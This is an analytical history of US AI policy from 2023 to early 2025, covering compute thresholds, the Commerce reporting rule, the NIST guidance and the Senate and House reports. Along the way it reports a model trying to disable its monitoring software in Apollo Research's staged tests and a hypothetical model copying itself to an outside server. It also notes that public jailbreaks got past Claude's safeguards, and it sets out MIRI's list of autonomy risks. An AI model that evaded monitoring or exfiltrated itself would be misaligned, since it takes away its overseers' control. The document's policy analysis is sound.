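In its proposed rule, Commerce specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A company that counted the pair as one would have halved its total, and could have trained a model with nearly twice the compute before reporting it.

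The order's threshold for clusters fits its threshold for models fairly well. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under 12 days. Training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, so about a month is more realistic.

The general threshold was higher than the compute used to train the largest models in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, put GPT-4, released that year, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or a fifth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25, calculated from the 405 billion parameters and roughly 15.6 trillion training tokens that Meta reported. By 2025 the largest models had passed the threshold, and Epoch estimated xAI's Grok 3 at a few times 10^26. Leading developers now rarely publish the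 figures needed for these calculations, so estimates for 2026 models are rougher. NTIA cited a projection that leading models could need 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s, which would be about 200 times the threshold based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. This threshold fits awkwardly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences may not have "broad data" or wide uses, and many biological design tools have far fewer than the tens of billions of parameters the definition requires. The order seems to prioritise getting reports from these developers over keeping the two provisions consistent.

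### The proposed rule of September 2024

The January survey was a single request, but Commerce wanted regular reports. On 9 September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced a proposed rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

The rule would have required a company to email the bureau each quarter if it had done a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one in the next six months. The same requirement would have applied to large computing clusters. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and take them a total of about 5,000 hours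 a year. For 15 companies, that is roughly 330 hours each, which is not much for businesses of that size.

The legal requirement to notify the bureau depended only on compute, regardless of whether a model could help anyone make a weapon. A company that trained a dangerous model with compute below the threshold therefore did not have to notify the bureau. The definition of a dual-use foundation model mattered mainly for the questions that followed notification.

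Commerce copied that definition into the text of the rule with all three examples, including evasion of control. In its Federal Register explanation, however, it quoted the definition only up to the words about serious risk, leaving out the examples. It did list self-replication among the test results it wanted, but in a passage about foreign adversaries and terrorists using AI models. In another passage, it warned that unpredictable models could cause dangerous accidents in military products. Commerce was therefore asking about a model's own behaviour, but it explained its interest in terms of misuse and reliability. This may simply reflect the law it was using, since defence supply is easier to connect with enemies and faulty equipment than with a model that deceives its developer.

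Under the proposed rule, the bureau could have asked about a model that copied itself to an outside server during a test, as in the earlier hypothetical case, and the company would have had to answer even though nobody was hurt. But the rule would not have required companies to report incidents when they happened. Because notices were quarterly and companies had 30 days to answer questions, the government might not have learned of the escape until about four months later.

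### NTIA and the "speculative" risk

In the same order, Biden asked for a report on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. NTIA received 332 comments in a public consultation and published the report on 30 July 2024.

NTIA judged open-weight models by their *marginal* risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models and other technology such as search engines. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out ever doing so. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act if a model crossed them. A fact sheet from NTIA (2024) presented this as support for making the main components of powerful models widely available.

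NTIA acknowledged a weakness in the approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release, when nobody can take it back. NTIA's partial solution was to watch the best closed models, since open ones tend to match them within months or years.

The NTIA report's glossary repeated all three of the order's examples, but its chapter on public safety discussed only CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. NTIA addressed evasion of control in an endnote, calling it an "as-yet speculative risk". It reasoned that harm from loss of control would probably require systems more capable than those known at the time, with access to more resources. AI agents could play the video game *Minecraft*, but they weren't reliable enough for most practical work. NTIA concluded that it could not yet discuss the risk in meaningful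 depth.

That was a fair description of the agents of mid-2024, but a poor reason to leave the subject to an endnote. NTIA was supposed to be advising on future models, and its own recommendations included tracking "unlikely risks". The endnote also gave a good reason to think open weights make this risk worse, because people can remove a model's safeguards and run it with more permissions than its developer intended. Still, NTIA didn't dismiss the risk completely. It called for research into the risk of AI deceiving people, and suggested AI agents' ability to manipulate the outside world as a possible warning sign.

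### Objections to the thresholds and the definition

Biden's order used both approaches that Altman had suggested to senators, a compute threshold and a definition based on capabilities, so it drew criticism for both.

The best-known example against numerical cut-offs is a pair of Meta models. NTIA pointed out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the larger model had enough parameters to meet the definition. This is strong evidence against a parameter threshold but weak evidence against a compute threshold. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on about 2 trillion, so by the formula above they took similar amounts of compute (roughly 7 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 operations).

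Compute thresholds have other problems. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to produce the same abilities, so a fixed threshold slowly lets more dangerous models through. NTIA expected any numerical measure to become outdated this way, and thought that personal computers might someday train models comparable to the best of 2024. Some harmful uses, such as making a fake video of a real person, never needed a large model. Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses to work through a problem after release. Epoch judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier and was weaker at many tasks.

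The case for compute is mostly practical. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how many operations it will use, but it can't test for dangerous abilities until it has a model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms and university researchers. NTIA criticized such measures but accepted them as a first step for choosing which models to examine. It wanted the government to consider nine other factors besides the parameter count, including the quality of the training data and test results. That seems about right, since a threshold is a decent way to decide whom to question but doesn't show whether a model is safe.

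Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, but gave no reason for choosing 10^26 operations as the threshold, so officials had no stated principle for deciding whether to raise or lower it. In the Federal Register, Commerce suggested that updates might limit how many more companies the rule would cover, which implies raising the threshold as the industry grows. But if better methods make each operation more productive, the threshold should fall to keep covering models of the same ability.

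Critics complained that the definition covered too much. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers, and NTIA listed cyber defence among the benefits of open models. "Could be easily modified" might cover almost any capable model whose weights are public, and "national economic security" could mean nearly anything. This breadth mattered little while the only consequence was a report from at most 15 companies. It would matter much more if an agency used the same words to decide who needs a licence, and licensing before release was one of the options NTIA wanted the government to keep open.

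### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also cancelled many of Biden's other actions. He formally notified Congress in March, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). He sent the letter under two statutes on emergency powers, presumably because Biden had also used such powers in the order. Biden's order had told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models on their machines.

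That instruction lapsed, as did the instruction to collect reports from domestic developers, the definition, and the interim thresholds. Comments on the proposed reporting rule closed in October 2024, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished that November. No final version appears to have followed, so the January 2024 survey seems to be the only round of reporting that companies had to complete.

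The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so the legal basis for such a survey did not depend on Biden's order. Guidance that NIST had already published was a separate matter, since it had never bound companies. In January 2025, Commerce had already put a compute threshold into another rule, the AI Diffusion Rule on exports. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes it as the first rule to restrict the export of model weights. The rule governed where a company could send a powerful model and did not replace the lost duty to report test results on self-replication.

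## NIST and AI Safety Institute guidance, 2024 to January 2025

Biden's order also directed NIST to write guidance for AI developers. By the time President Trump revoked the order, NIST had published a finished document on generative AI and two drafts of another on misuse. The drafts came from the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new body inside NIST that Vice President Kamala Harris had announced in November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. Like the rest of NIST, AISI could test and advise but could not compel companies to act. No statute had created it, so a later administration was free to change it. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

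### The Generative AI Profile

The finished document, known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, came out on 26 July 2024. It is a companion to NIST's risk framework of January 2023 and is just as voluntary. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and the profile is for organisations that use it as well as those that build it. NIST listed twelve risks:

| Risk | What it covers |
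|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements made confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing resources |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, or outputs that are too alike |
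| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Large-scale disinformation |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child abuse material, fake sexual images |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable data or parts from other suppliers |

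Only the CBRN and information security entries describe risks that approach catastrophe, and neither sets a minimum severity. The information security entry covers automated attacks on software flaws, but also ordinary phishing emails.

NIST expressed limited concern about AI helping people make or use weapons. It cited studies in which chatbots gave people minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered, and noted that making and using a weapon still takes expertise, materials and equipment. It thought specialised design tools trained on scientific data might help more than chatbots. The chatbot studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

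Loss of control and scheming are not on the list. NIST explained that it had kept to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base", and that it had not considered "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". ("GAI" is its abbreviation for generative AI.)

NIST was reasonable to ask for evidence, but it applied the test unevenly. It begins its section on weapons with "In the future" and concedes that some of the abilities described "lie beyond the reach of existing GAI tools". There was also some evidence of deception by AI systems, such as the robot hand that fooled its human supervisor in 2017. A short entry noting that the evidence was thin would have been more consistent than leaving deception out.

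In a footnote, NIST suggested sorting the twelve risks into malfunctions, misuse and wider social effects, a scheme it took partly from an international scientific report that the British government published in May 2024. That report listed loss of control under malfunctions, but NIST's version of the group includes only confabulation, bias, privacy, dangerous recommendations and supply-chain problems.

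NIST also shortened the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model in another footnote. It quoted the technical features, such as training on broad data and having tens of billions of parameters, but left out the part about serious risk. As quoted, the definition would cover almost any large language model, dangerous or not.

### Seven objectives for managing misuse

On the same day, the AI Safety Institute published a first draft of its own guidelines, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also called NIST AI 800-1. The draft was much more specific and was mainly for the companies that build the models. A second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed on 15 January 2025. Both drafts set out seven objectives, and the wording below follows the second.

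1. **Identify potential misuse risk.** Before training a model, the developer looks at similar models already in use and estimates what the new one will be able to do. It then writes "threat profiles", which set out who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help and what harm would follow. It estimates how likely and how bad each case is.
2. **Plan to manage misuse risk.** The developer decides which safeguards each dangerous ability calls for, and what to do if they prove inadequate.
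3. **Protect the model from unauthorized access.** This covers outside thieves and dishonest employees. If a model is safe only while it stays secret, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is low enough.
4. **Measure misuse risk.** Testers can begin with cheap automated tests and move to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. They should help the model to do its best, for example by fine-tuning it, because an attacker might do the same. Red teams then try to get past the safeguards.
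5. **Mitigate misuse risk before deployments.** Safeguards should match the risk. The developer should also consider leaving a margin of safety, since attackers keep learning after a model comes out.
6. **Monitor and respond to misuse.** Developers should watch for abuse, promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and pay people who find flaws.
7. **Disclose misuse risk management practices.** Developers should publish regular reports and share verified cases of misuse with incident databases.

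The most useful part of the second draft is probably its advice on measurement. NIST recommended "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, but they might ask them to make a harmless one that requires similar techniques. NIST advised looking closely at the best performers even if the average participant improved only slightly. This makes sense because an attack needs only one person who succeeds.

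A full laboratory study is expensive, and NIST offered small developers a cheaper alternative. If an earlier model has been through such a study and a new model does much worse than it on written questions about laboratory problems, the new model's developer might conclude, without running its own study, that the risk is manageable.

The second draft also considered a wider range of attackers than the order's weapons example, which was limited to non-experts. NIST's sample attackers included a lone amateur, an organised violent group, and a person with a PhD or similar experience in a relevant field.

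### Whether deception and loss of control are in scope

NIST defined misuse risk in the glossary as the risk that a model "will be deliberately misused to cause harm". It noted in both drafts that the guidelines do not cover accidental AI harms to public safety. They therefore exclude cases in which a model escapes its developer's control without anyone intending it.

The introduction to the July draft included "aid deception and obfuscation" in a list of ways to misuse a model. The words come from the order's third example, about models that evade human control through deception. NIST kept the deception but dropped the evasion of control, so the phrase described something a person does with a model. The introduction to the January draft has a similar list without the phrase. Since both lists only give examples, using a model to deceive others could still count as misuse, but neither draft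 covers a model that deceives its own developer.

Both drafts nonetheless reprint the order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the words about evading human control. A model could therefore meet the definition because it was good at evading control, even though none of the seven objectives address that ability.

If a model copied itself to an outside server during a test, as in the earlier example, there would be no misuse to report under the seventh objective because no malicious person was involved. Some of the security advice would still help, since NIST recommended protections against anyone moving large amounts of data, such as a model's weights, off the developer's systems. But NIST discussed insider threats in terms of employees and contractors, so a developer would have to work out for itself that a model could also be an insider threat.

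### Comments on the first draft

Bourgon's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised the gap in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). MIRI accepted the draft's focus on malicious actors but noted a need for future guidance on accidents and misalignment, where a system's goals differ from those its developers intended. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, raised a related concern in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It wanted NIST to address networks of AI agents in which one misuse can cascade from system to system. It also asked for a way to report incidents, although the draft already suggested sharing some with databases.

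NIST had excluded loss of control from the start, so nobody had much reason to argue for keeping it out, and industry's complaints were about other things. In its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, asked NIST to recognise how limited the tools for measuring misuse were, and to label practices as "aspirational" where NIST could not yet give technical guidance.

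That objection would apply even more strongly to loss of control, for which tests were cruder. The draft's method also starts by identifying the attacker, and there is none when the model acts on its own. These are good reasons to cover loss of control in a separate document, as MIRI's comment allowed for. NIST had not published one when Biden left office.

### What changed in the second draft

NIST received comments from more than 70 experts. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's announcement of the second draft, listed the main additions, which included appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and hacking, as well as advice for other businesses such as cloud providers and app stores. NIST also put more weight on marginal risk, the measure NTIA had used for open models, and adapted the guidelines for open-model developers.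 The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

The announcement did not mention that NIST had softened several of the strictest passages.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is too much | Set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile | Match expected abilities to safeguards, weighing costs and benefits |
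| Release | Deploy only if misuse risk is adequately managed; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | If risk cannot be adequately managed, decide whether to modify or delay |
| Outside scrutiny | Inform independent people who are able to disclose failings publicly | Inform other developers and businesses, to advance the science of AI safety |
| If safeguards are not enough | Change the plan significantly, "or else not develop the model at all" | Change the plan significantly, delaying development if necessary |

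The first change is easy to defend. A company can't do much with a numerical limit on risk if it can't measure the risk reliably, and SIIA was right that the tools were poor. NIST's decision to remove cancellation and the option of not building a model is harder to understand. Poor measurement makes those options more important, and NIST's own 2023 framework had advised developers to stop when catastrophic risks were present. The second draft still told developers to adjust or halt work on a model if they learned of an increased risk of theft.

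Since both versions were voluntary, the softening matters mainly for any later contract or statute that might have made the guidelines a condition.

NIST never seems to have finished the guidelines. Trump revoked the order five days after the second draft came out, but the draft also relied on the 2020 AI statute and on an October 2024 presidential memorandum that had given the institute testing tasks. NIST accepted comments until 15 March 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the expanded supply chain guidance in March 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a news article updated in March 2026, described the guidelines as an active project as of August 2025.

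### Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024, while it was still collecting comments on the first draft, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set terms for letting the institute test its major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure the models' abilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing*, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

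The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). They complemented the reporting duty in Biden's order, because that duty covered only tests that companies had chosen to run. The institute could now choose its own tests, but only for as long as the companies cooperated, and the agreements gave it no power to delay a release.

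### The tests of November and December 2024

In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published two joint reports on pre-deployment tests, one in November on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one in December on OpenAI's o1. Testers had access to both models before release, but the reports came out afterwards, so the public could not have used them to object to a launch.

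Both reports covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The US testers gave o1 40 public hacking puzzles, in which the solver must break into a practice system or crack a code to find hidden text. The model solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models tested. The biology tests covered practical research tasks. NIST later reported that in joint pilot studies by the two institutes, models worked better with DNA and protein sequences when they could run code and use standard biology software. Testing a model without such tools can therefore understate what it can do.

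The testers also tested Claude's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks. In most cases the jailbreaks worked, and the model answered requests it should have refused. This supports defining a dual-use foundation model without regard to its safeguards, as the order does.

The tests of AI development were the most closely related to loss of control. The US testers asked each model to work as an agent, writing and running its own code to improve the quality or speed of another machine learning model. A score of 0 percent meant no improvement, and 100 percent meant the best improvement that humans had achieved. Claude averaged 57 percent and o1 48 percent. The companies have since replaced both models several times, so these scores and those for hacking are out of date.

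Such a test is relevant to autonomy, since the model has to work through many steps without help, and to how far AI could speed up AI research. But it measures whether a model can do the work, not whether it would hide something from its developer or resist correction. Neither report listed deception or self-replication among the abilities tested, although the order's reporting requirement had covered self-replication.

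Basic tests for deception were possible by then. Before o1's release, Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, tested the model in staged scenarios and found that, when strongly instructed to pursue a goal, it sometimes tried to switch off the software monitoring it. A model that misbehaves in a staged scenario might not do so in ordinary use, but the results were the kind of evidence NIST had asked for in July when it set speculative risks aside.

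## Bipartisan reports and extreme-risk proposals of 2024

NIST's 2024 guidance covered people who misuse AI but not models that escape control. Others in Washington also had to decide that year whether to address both dangers. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report for the State Department by the small consultancy Gladstone AI, gave them equal weight. In April, four senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed a licensing system that covered only weapons and hacking, and they turned it into a bill in December. A Senate working group published a policy roadmap in May, and a House task force reported in December.

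| Document | Main harms named | Loss of control | What it would have required of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone report, February | Weaponization and loss of control | Named and defined | Licences, with civil and criminal liability |
| Romney framework, April | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | Not named | A licence before release |
| Senate roadmap, May | A wide range, from lost jobs to "doomsday scenarios" | Only indirectly, in a passage on artificial general intelligence | Nothing |
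| House report, December | Mostly bias, privacy, fraud and lost jobs | Not among the findings | Nothing |
| Romney bill, December | The framework's four, plus radiological threats | Not named | Tests before release, and a possible ban |

None of the five sets a severity floor.

### The Gladstone report

The State Department commissioned the report from Gladstone in late 2022, under a contract that TIME put at $250,000. Gladstone was a four-person firm, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. Over thirteen months, Harris and colleagues spoke to more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies, security experts, and formal and informal contacts inside the leading AI companies. The report became public on 11 March 2024. A disclaimer on its first page states that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the government.

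Harris and colleagues used "weaponization" to mean misuse on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. They were especially worried that a foreign power would steal an American model and turn it against the United States. They described loss of control as a failure in which a future system becomes "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This definition is so strict that it would exclude a model that copied itself to an outside server if engineers deleted the copy two days later.

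The Gladstone report also tied loss of control to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that outperforms humans in every economically or strategically important field. Its definition of loss of control therefore covers a possible future disaster but not misbehaviour by the models of 2024, and it assumes that the system has the wrong goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), pointed out that people could lose control without any such fault, because competition might push them to deliberately hand more and more power to AI systems.

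The plan starts with the executive branch, which would spend one to three years putting temporary safeguards on developers, monitoring the technology and controlling the supply of AI chips. Meanwhile the government would train officials, write plans for AI emergencies and fund safety research. Congress would then create a licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, and make developers liable for harm under civil and criminal law. The last stage is a set of international rules, with a new agency to check that countries follow them.

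Harris and colleagues decided how strict the licences should be using a measure they called the AI breakout timeline, which is the time someone would need to train from scratch a model that matches the best existing one. Emergency planners would say how much warning they need, and the regulator would set its limits to provide it. In the worked example, the limits ensure that a newcomer would need 18 months to produce an equivalent of GPT-4, even on worst-case assumptions.

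Mowshowitz reported that Gladstone's example put models trained with more than 10^25 operations in a top tier, considered too dangerous to develop for now because of the risk of losing control. GPT-4 was already over that limit, as was the largest Llama 3.1 model, released that July. Mowshowitz supported the general design but thought the lowest realistic limit for a ban was 10^27. A reply from Gladstone's side said that all the numbers were illustrations and that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. That is a fair defence of the method, but Mowshowitz was right that people would treat the numbers as a proposal.

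Mowshowitz agreed with the report's conclusions but made a more serious complaint about its evidence. He noted that its account of unprepared AI companies rested on remarks from three of about 200 people interviewed. A sceptic could assume that these were the three most worried. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of the interviewees thought their company was unprepared, which seems an obvious figure to include. Some of the people Gladstone asked put the chance of an AI catastrophe with "global and irreversible" effects during 2024 at between 4 and 20 percent. No such catastrophe occurred, but that doesn't refute odds this low. Like the witnesses of 2023, the report relied on theoretical arguments about loss of control because it lacked direct evidence.

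According to TIME, the report also suggested that the government "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for offenders. Four months later, NTIA advised the opposite in another government-funded report.

### The senators' framework on extreme risks

Romney wrote the proposal with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat; Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican; and Angus King, a Maine independent. They sent it to the leaders of the Senate working group on 16 April 2024. Their letter, which appears in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024), limits "extreme risks" to the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

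*Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) is a two-page proposal. AGORA labels it "enacted", but Congress never voted on it. The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. A model must also be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

The senators wanted oversight at three points. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would check who their customers are and report big purchases. Developers would notify the government before training a model, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. They would also need a licence before releasing it, possibly tiered so that a low-risk model might be approved for open release while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers. The senators left open who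 would run the system, suggesting the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or an interagency committee.

Loss of control is not among the four named risks, and the senators gave no reason for leaving it out. The licensing test "would only consider" safeguards against those four. In their letter, the senators said the framework was meant to add to proposals on other risks, not to exclude them, but the other risks they listed were disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, not loss of control. They had almost certainly heard of it, because they quoted a British government paper on how AI might help people design weapons, and the same paper had a section on loss of control.

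This is probably because the senators' sources were mostly security officials, who had warned them about enemies and terrorists. The letter cites the defence, state and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the FBI. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, for example, had told a Senate committee that a small group with powerful enough AI tools could secretly develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The senators admitted that a determined person could already find much of the information online, but they worried that one tool might gather it all for people with no expertise.

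In its letter to Romney of 17 May, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but said it should also require tests for risks from model autonomy, such as a model copying its own weights to a less secure location, launching a cyberattack to get more resources, or manipulating its operators. MIRI argued that because these risks can arise without a malicious user, developers have to test for them during training and internal use as well as before release.

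MIRI acknowledged that autonomy is hard to test for. A misuse test measures what people can get a model to do, while an autonomy test has to identify everything the model could do by itself, which nobody knew how to measure. This helps explain why a drafter might prefer to address only weapons. MIRI argued that the difficulty called for more research, and that security measures against theft would, at least at first, also help keep a model from escaping.

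### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

The senators did not take MIRI's main suggestion. On 19 December they introduced their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, with a fifth sponsor, the New Hampshire Democrat Maggie Hassan. The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added radiological weapons to the list of risks.

The bill replaced the licence with a review. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would design a test, and the developer would run it and submit the results before release. The office would compare the results with how well a person could create such a threat without the model. NTIA and NIST also used this idea, called marginal risk. The office could then open a review lasting up to 90 days and prohibit the release if the developer had not done enough about the risks. The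 developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill is weaker than the framework in one respect, because a developer would no longer need the government's permission and could proceed unless the government objected. The bill doesn't clearly say whether the developer must wait out the 90 days, and it leaves timelines to later regulations. But anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and breaking other rules could cost $1 million a day.

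The bill is narrower than the framework on loss of control. The office "may not require" developers to use its evaluations to test for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and its red-teaming standards have the same limit. Officials could not have prohibited a model's release solely because they learned it was deceiving its developer. They could have mentioned the deception in a report to Congress, since the office would have had to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years.

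The bill would mostly not cover a model that copies itself to an outside server. It defines deployment as an action by the developer, so an escape isn't a deployment, and it doesn't require developers to report incidents. It might still have helped indirectly, because breaking out of a company's computers can take hacking skill, which the cyber tests might have revealed, and because the bill required developers to meet standards for protecting their weights.

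Some supporters described the bill as broader than it was. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, an announcement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie wrote that it would guard against the "misuse and misalignment" of powerful models, but the bill's text never mentions misalignment. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, more accurately said that the bill dealt "exclusively" with the five listed threats.

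IBM had already argued against this kind of law. *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (Roll Call, 2024) reports that Chris Padilla, an IBM vice president, argued that Congress should not require licences and should instead let courts hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause. He also thought that many developers examining an open model would find its dangers better than one company examining its own product. That may work for software flaws that somebody can fix, but it works less well for a model that helps to make a weapon, because nobody can recall the copies.

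### The Senate roadmap

Romney's letter went to the Senate AI Working Group, which consisted of majority leader Chuck Schumer, fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The group held the nine AI Insight Forums in 2023, with more than 150 experts, and published its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024.

The Senate AI Working Group's most definite request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. It also supported funding the AI Safety Institute and including work on AI-enhanced CBRN threats in any emergency defence spending. The introduction to its report lists "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" among the reasons the four senators had come together, but gives their December 2023 forum on such scenarios the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

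The passage on AGI is in the chapter on national security. The senators acknowledged that nobody knew whether or when general-purpose systems would become AGI, and that experts disagreed on what the term meant. They asked committees to define AGI, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and base a policy on the answers. That order is sensible, but the senators set no deadline and gave no starting estimate. The passage concerns the arrival of AGI and does not describe what might go wrong.

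The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They asked committees to decide when the law should require an evaluation before release. They also wanted a "resilient risk regime", as quoted in the law firm publication MoFo Tech. It would be based on what a system can do and would cover short-, medium- and long-term risks. The senators did not say which abilities should count, so the regime may or may not cover deception or self-replication.

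IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the roadmap, and Roll Call wrote that the senators had "largely sidestepped" the threat to humans. Roll Call counted a single mention of existential risk in the roadmap and its accompanying material, which is a bit harsh given the doomsday line and the passage on AGI. It also quoted Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, who argued that waiting for concrete harms before regulating advanced AI would almost certainly mean acting too late. The Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* praised the senators' grasp of the subject but said regulating the riskiest systems was urgent. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, welcomed the roadmap, according to Lawfare.

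The Senate AI Working Group wrote in the roadmap that it was "not an exhaustive menu of policy proposals" and was meant to find areas of consensus and help the committees that write legislation. AI involves the work of too many committees for any one of them to handle it alone. But as majority leader, Schumer had more say than anyone over which bills reached the Senate floor, and he could have told the committees which risks he wanted a bill to cover.

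### The House task force report

The House task force had 24 members from both parties, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as chair and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. The task force met more than 100 experts and published 66 findings and 89 recommendations on 17 December 2024, two days before Romney introduced his bill. They covered subjects including privacy, copyright, farming and health care.

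None of the 66 findings appears to concern a model that deceives its operators or escapes their control. The task force discussed AI help with making weapons mainly in relation to open models. It found limited evidence for restricting them and advised Congress to keep monitoring the risks, much as NTIA had done in July. The task force wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors. That approach suits a medical device or a loan decision, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for a general-purpose model that misbehaves before its developer sells it.

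This is surprising given Lieu's own views. He had signed the 2023 open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2024 he told Roll Call that he was still concerned. He said that he and Representative Sara Jacobs had put a provision in the House defence bill requiring a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But he said "we're still gathering data and trying to explore" how to stop AI from giving out instructions for weapons.

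Critics with different concerns about AI found the bipartisan House AI Task Force's report too vague. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained of "few meaningful policy recommendations" in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. She was concerned with present harms such as discrimination, and thought the report leaned heavily towards adopting AI even where the benefits were unproven. Another group, quoted in Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence*, wanted more emphasis on "catastrophic risks" and more detail about how and when the proposed rules would appear.

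The members replied that their report was "not the final word on AI" and conceded that they had not fully explored many important issues, including international cooperation, supply chains and antitrust, according to Claims Journal (2024). They also recommended that Congress proceed in small steps as the technology changes. That approach is reasonable for most of the 66 findings, where Congress can correct a mistake later, but it is much less reassuring for a risk whose harm people might not be able to reverse.

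### What the two parties could agree on

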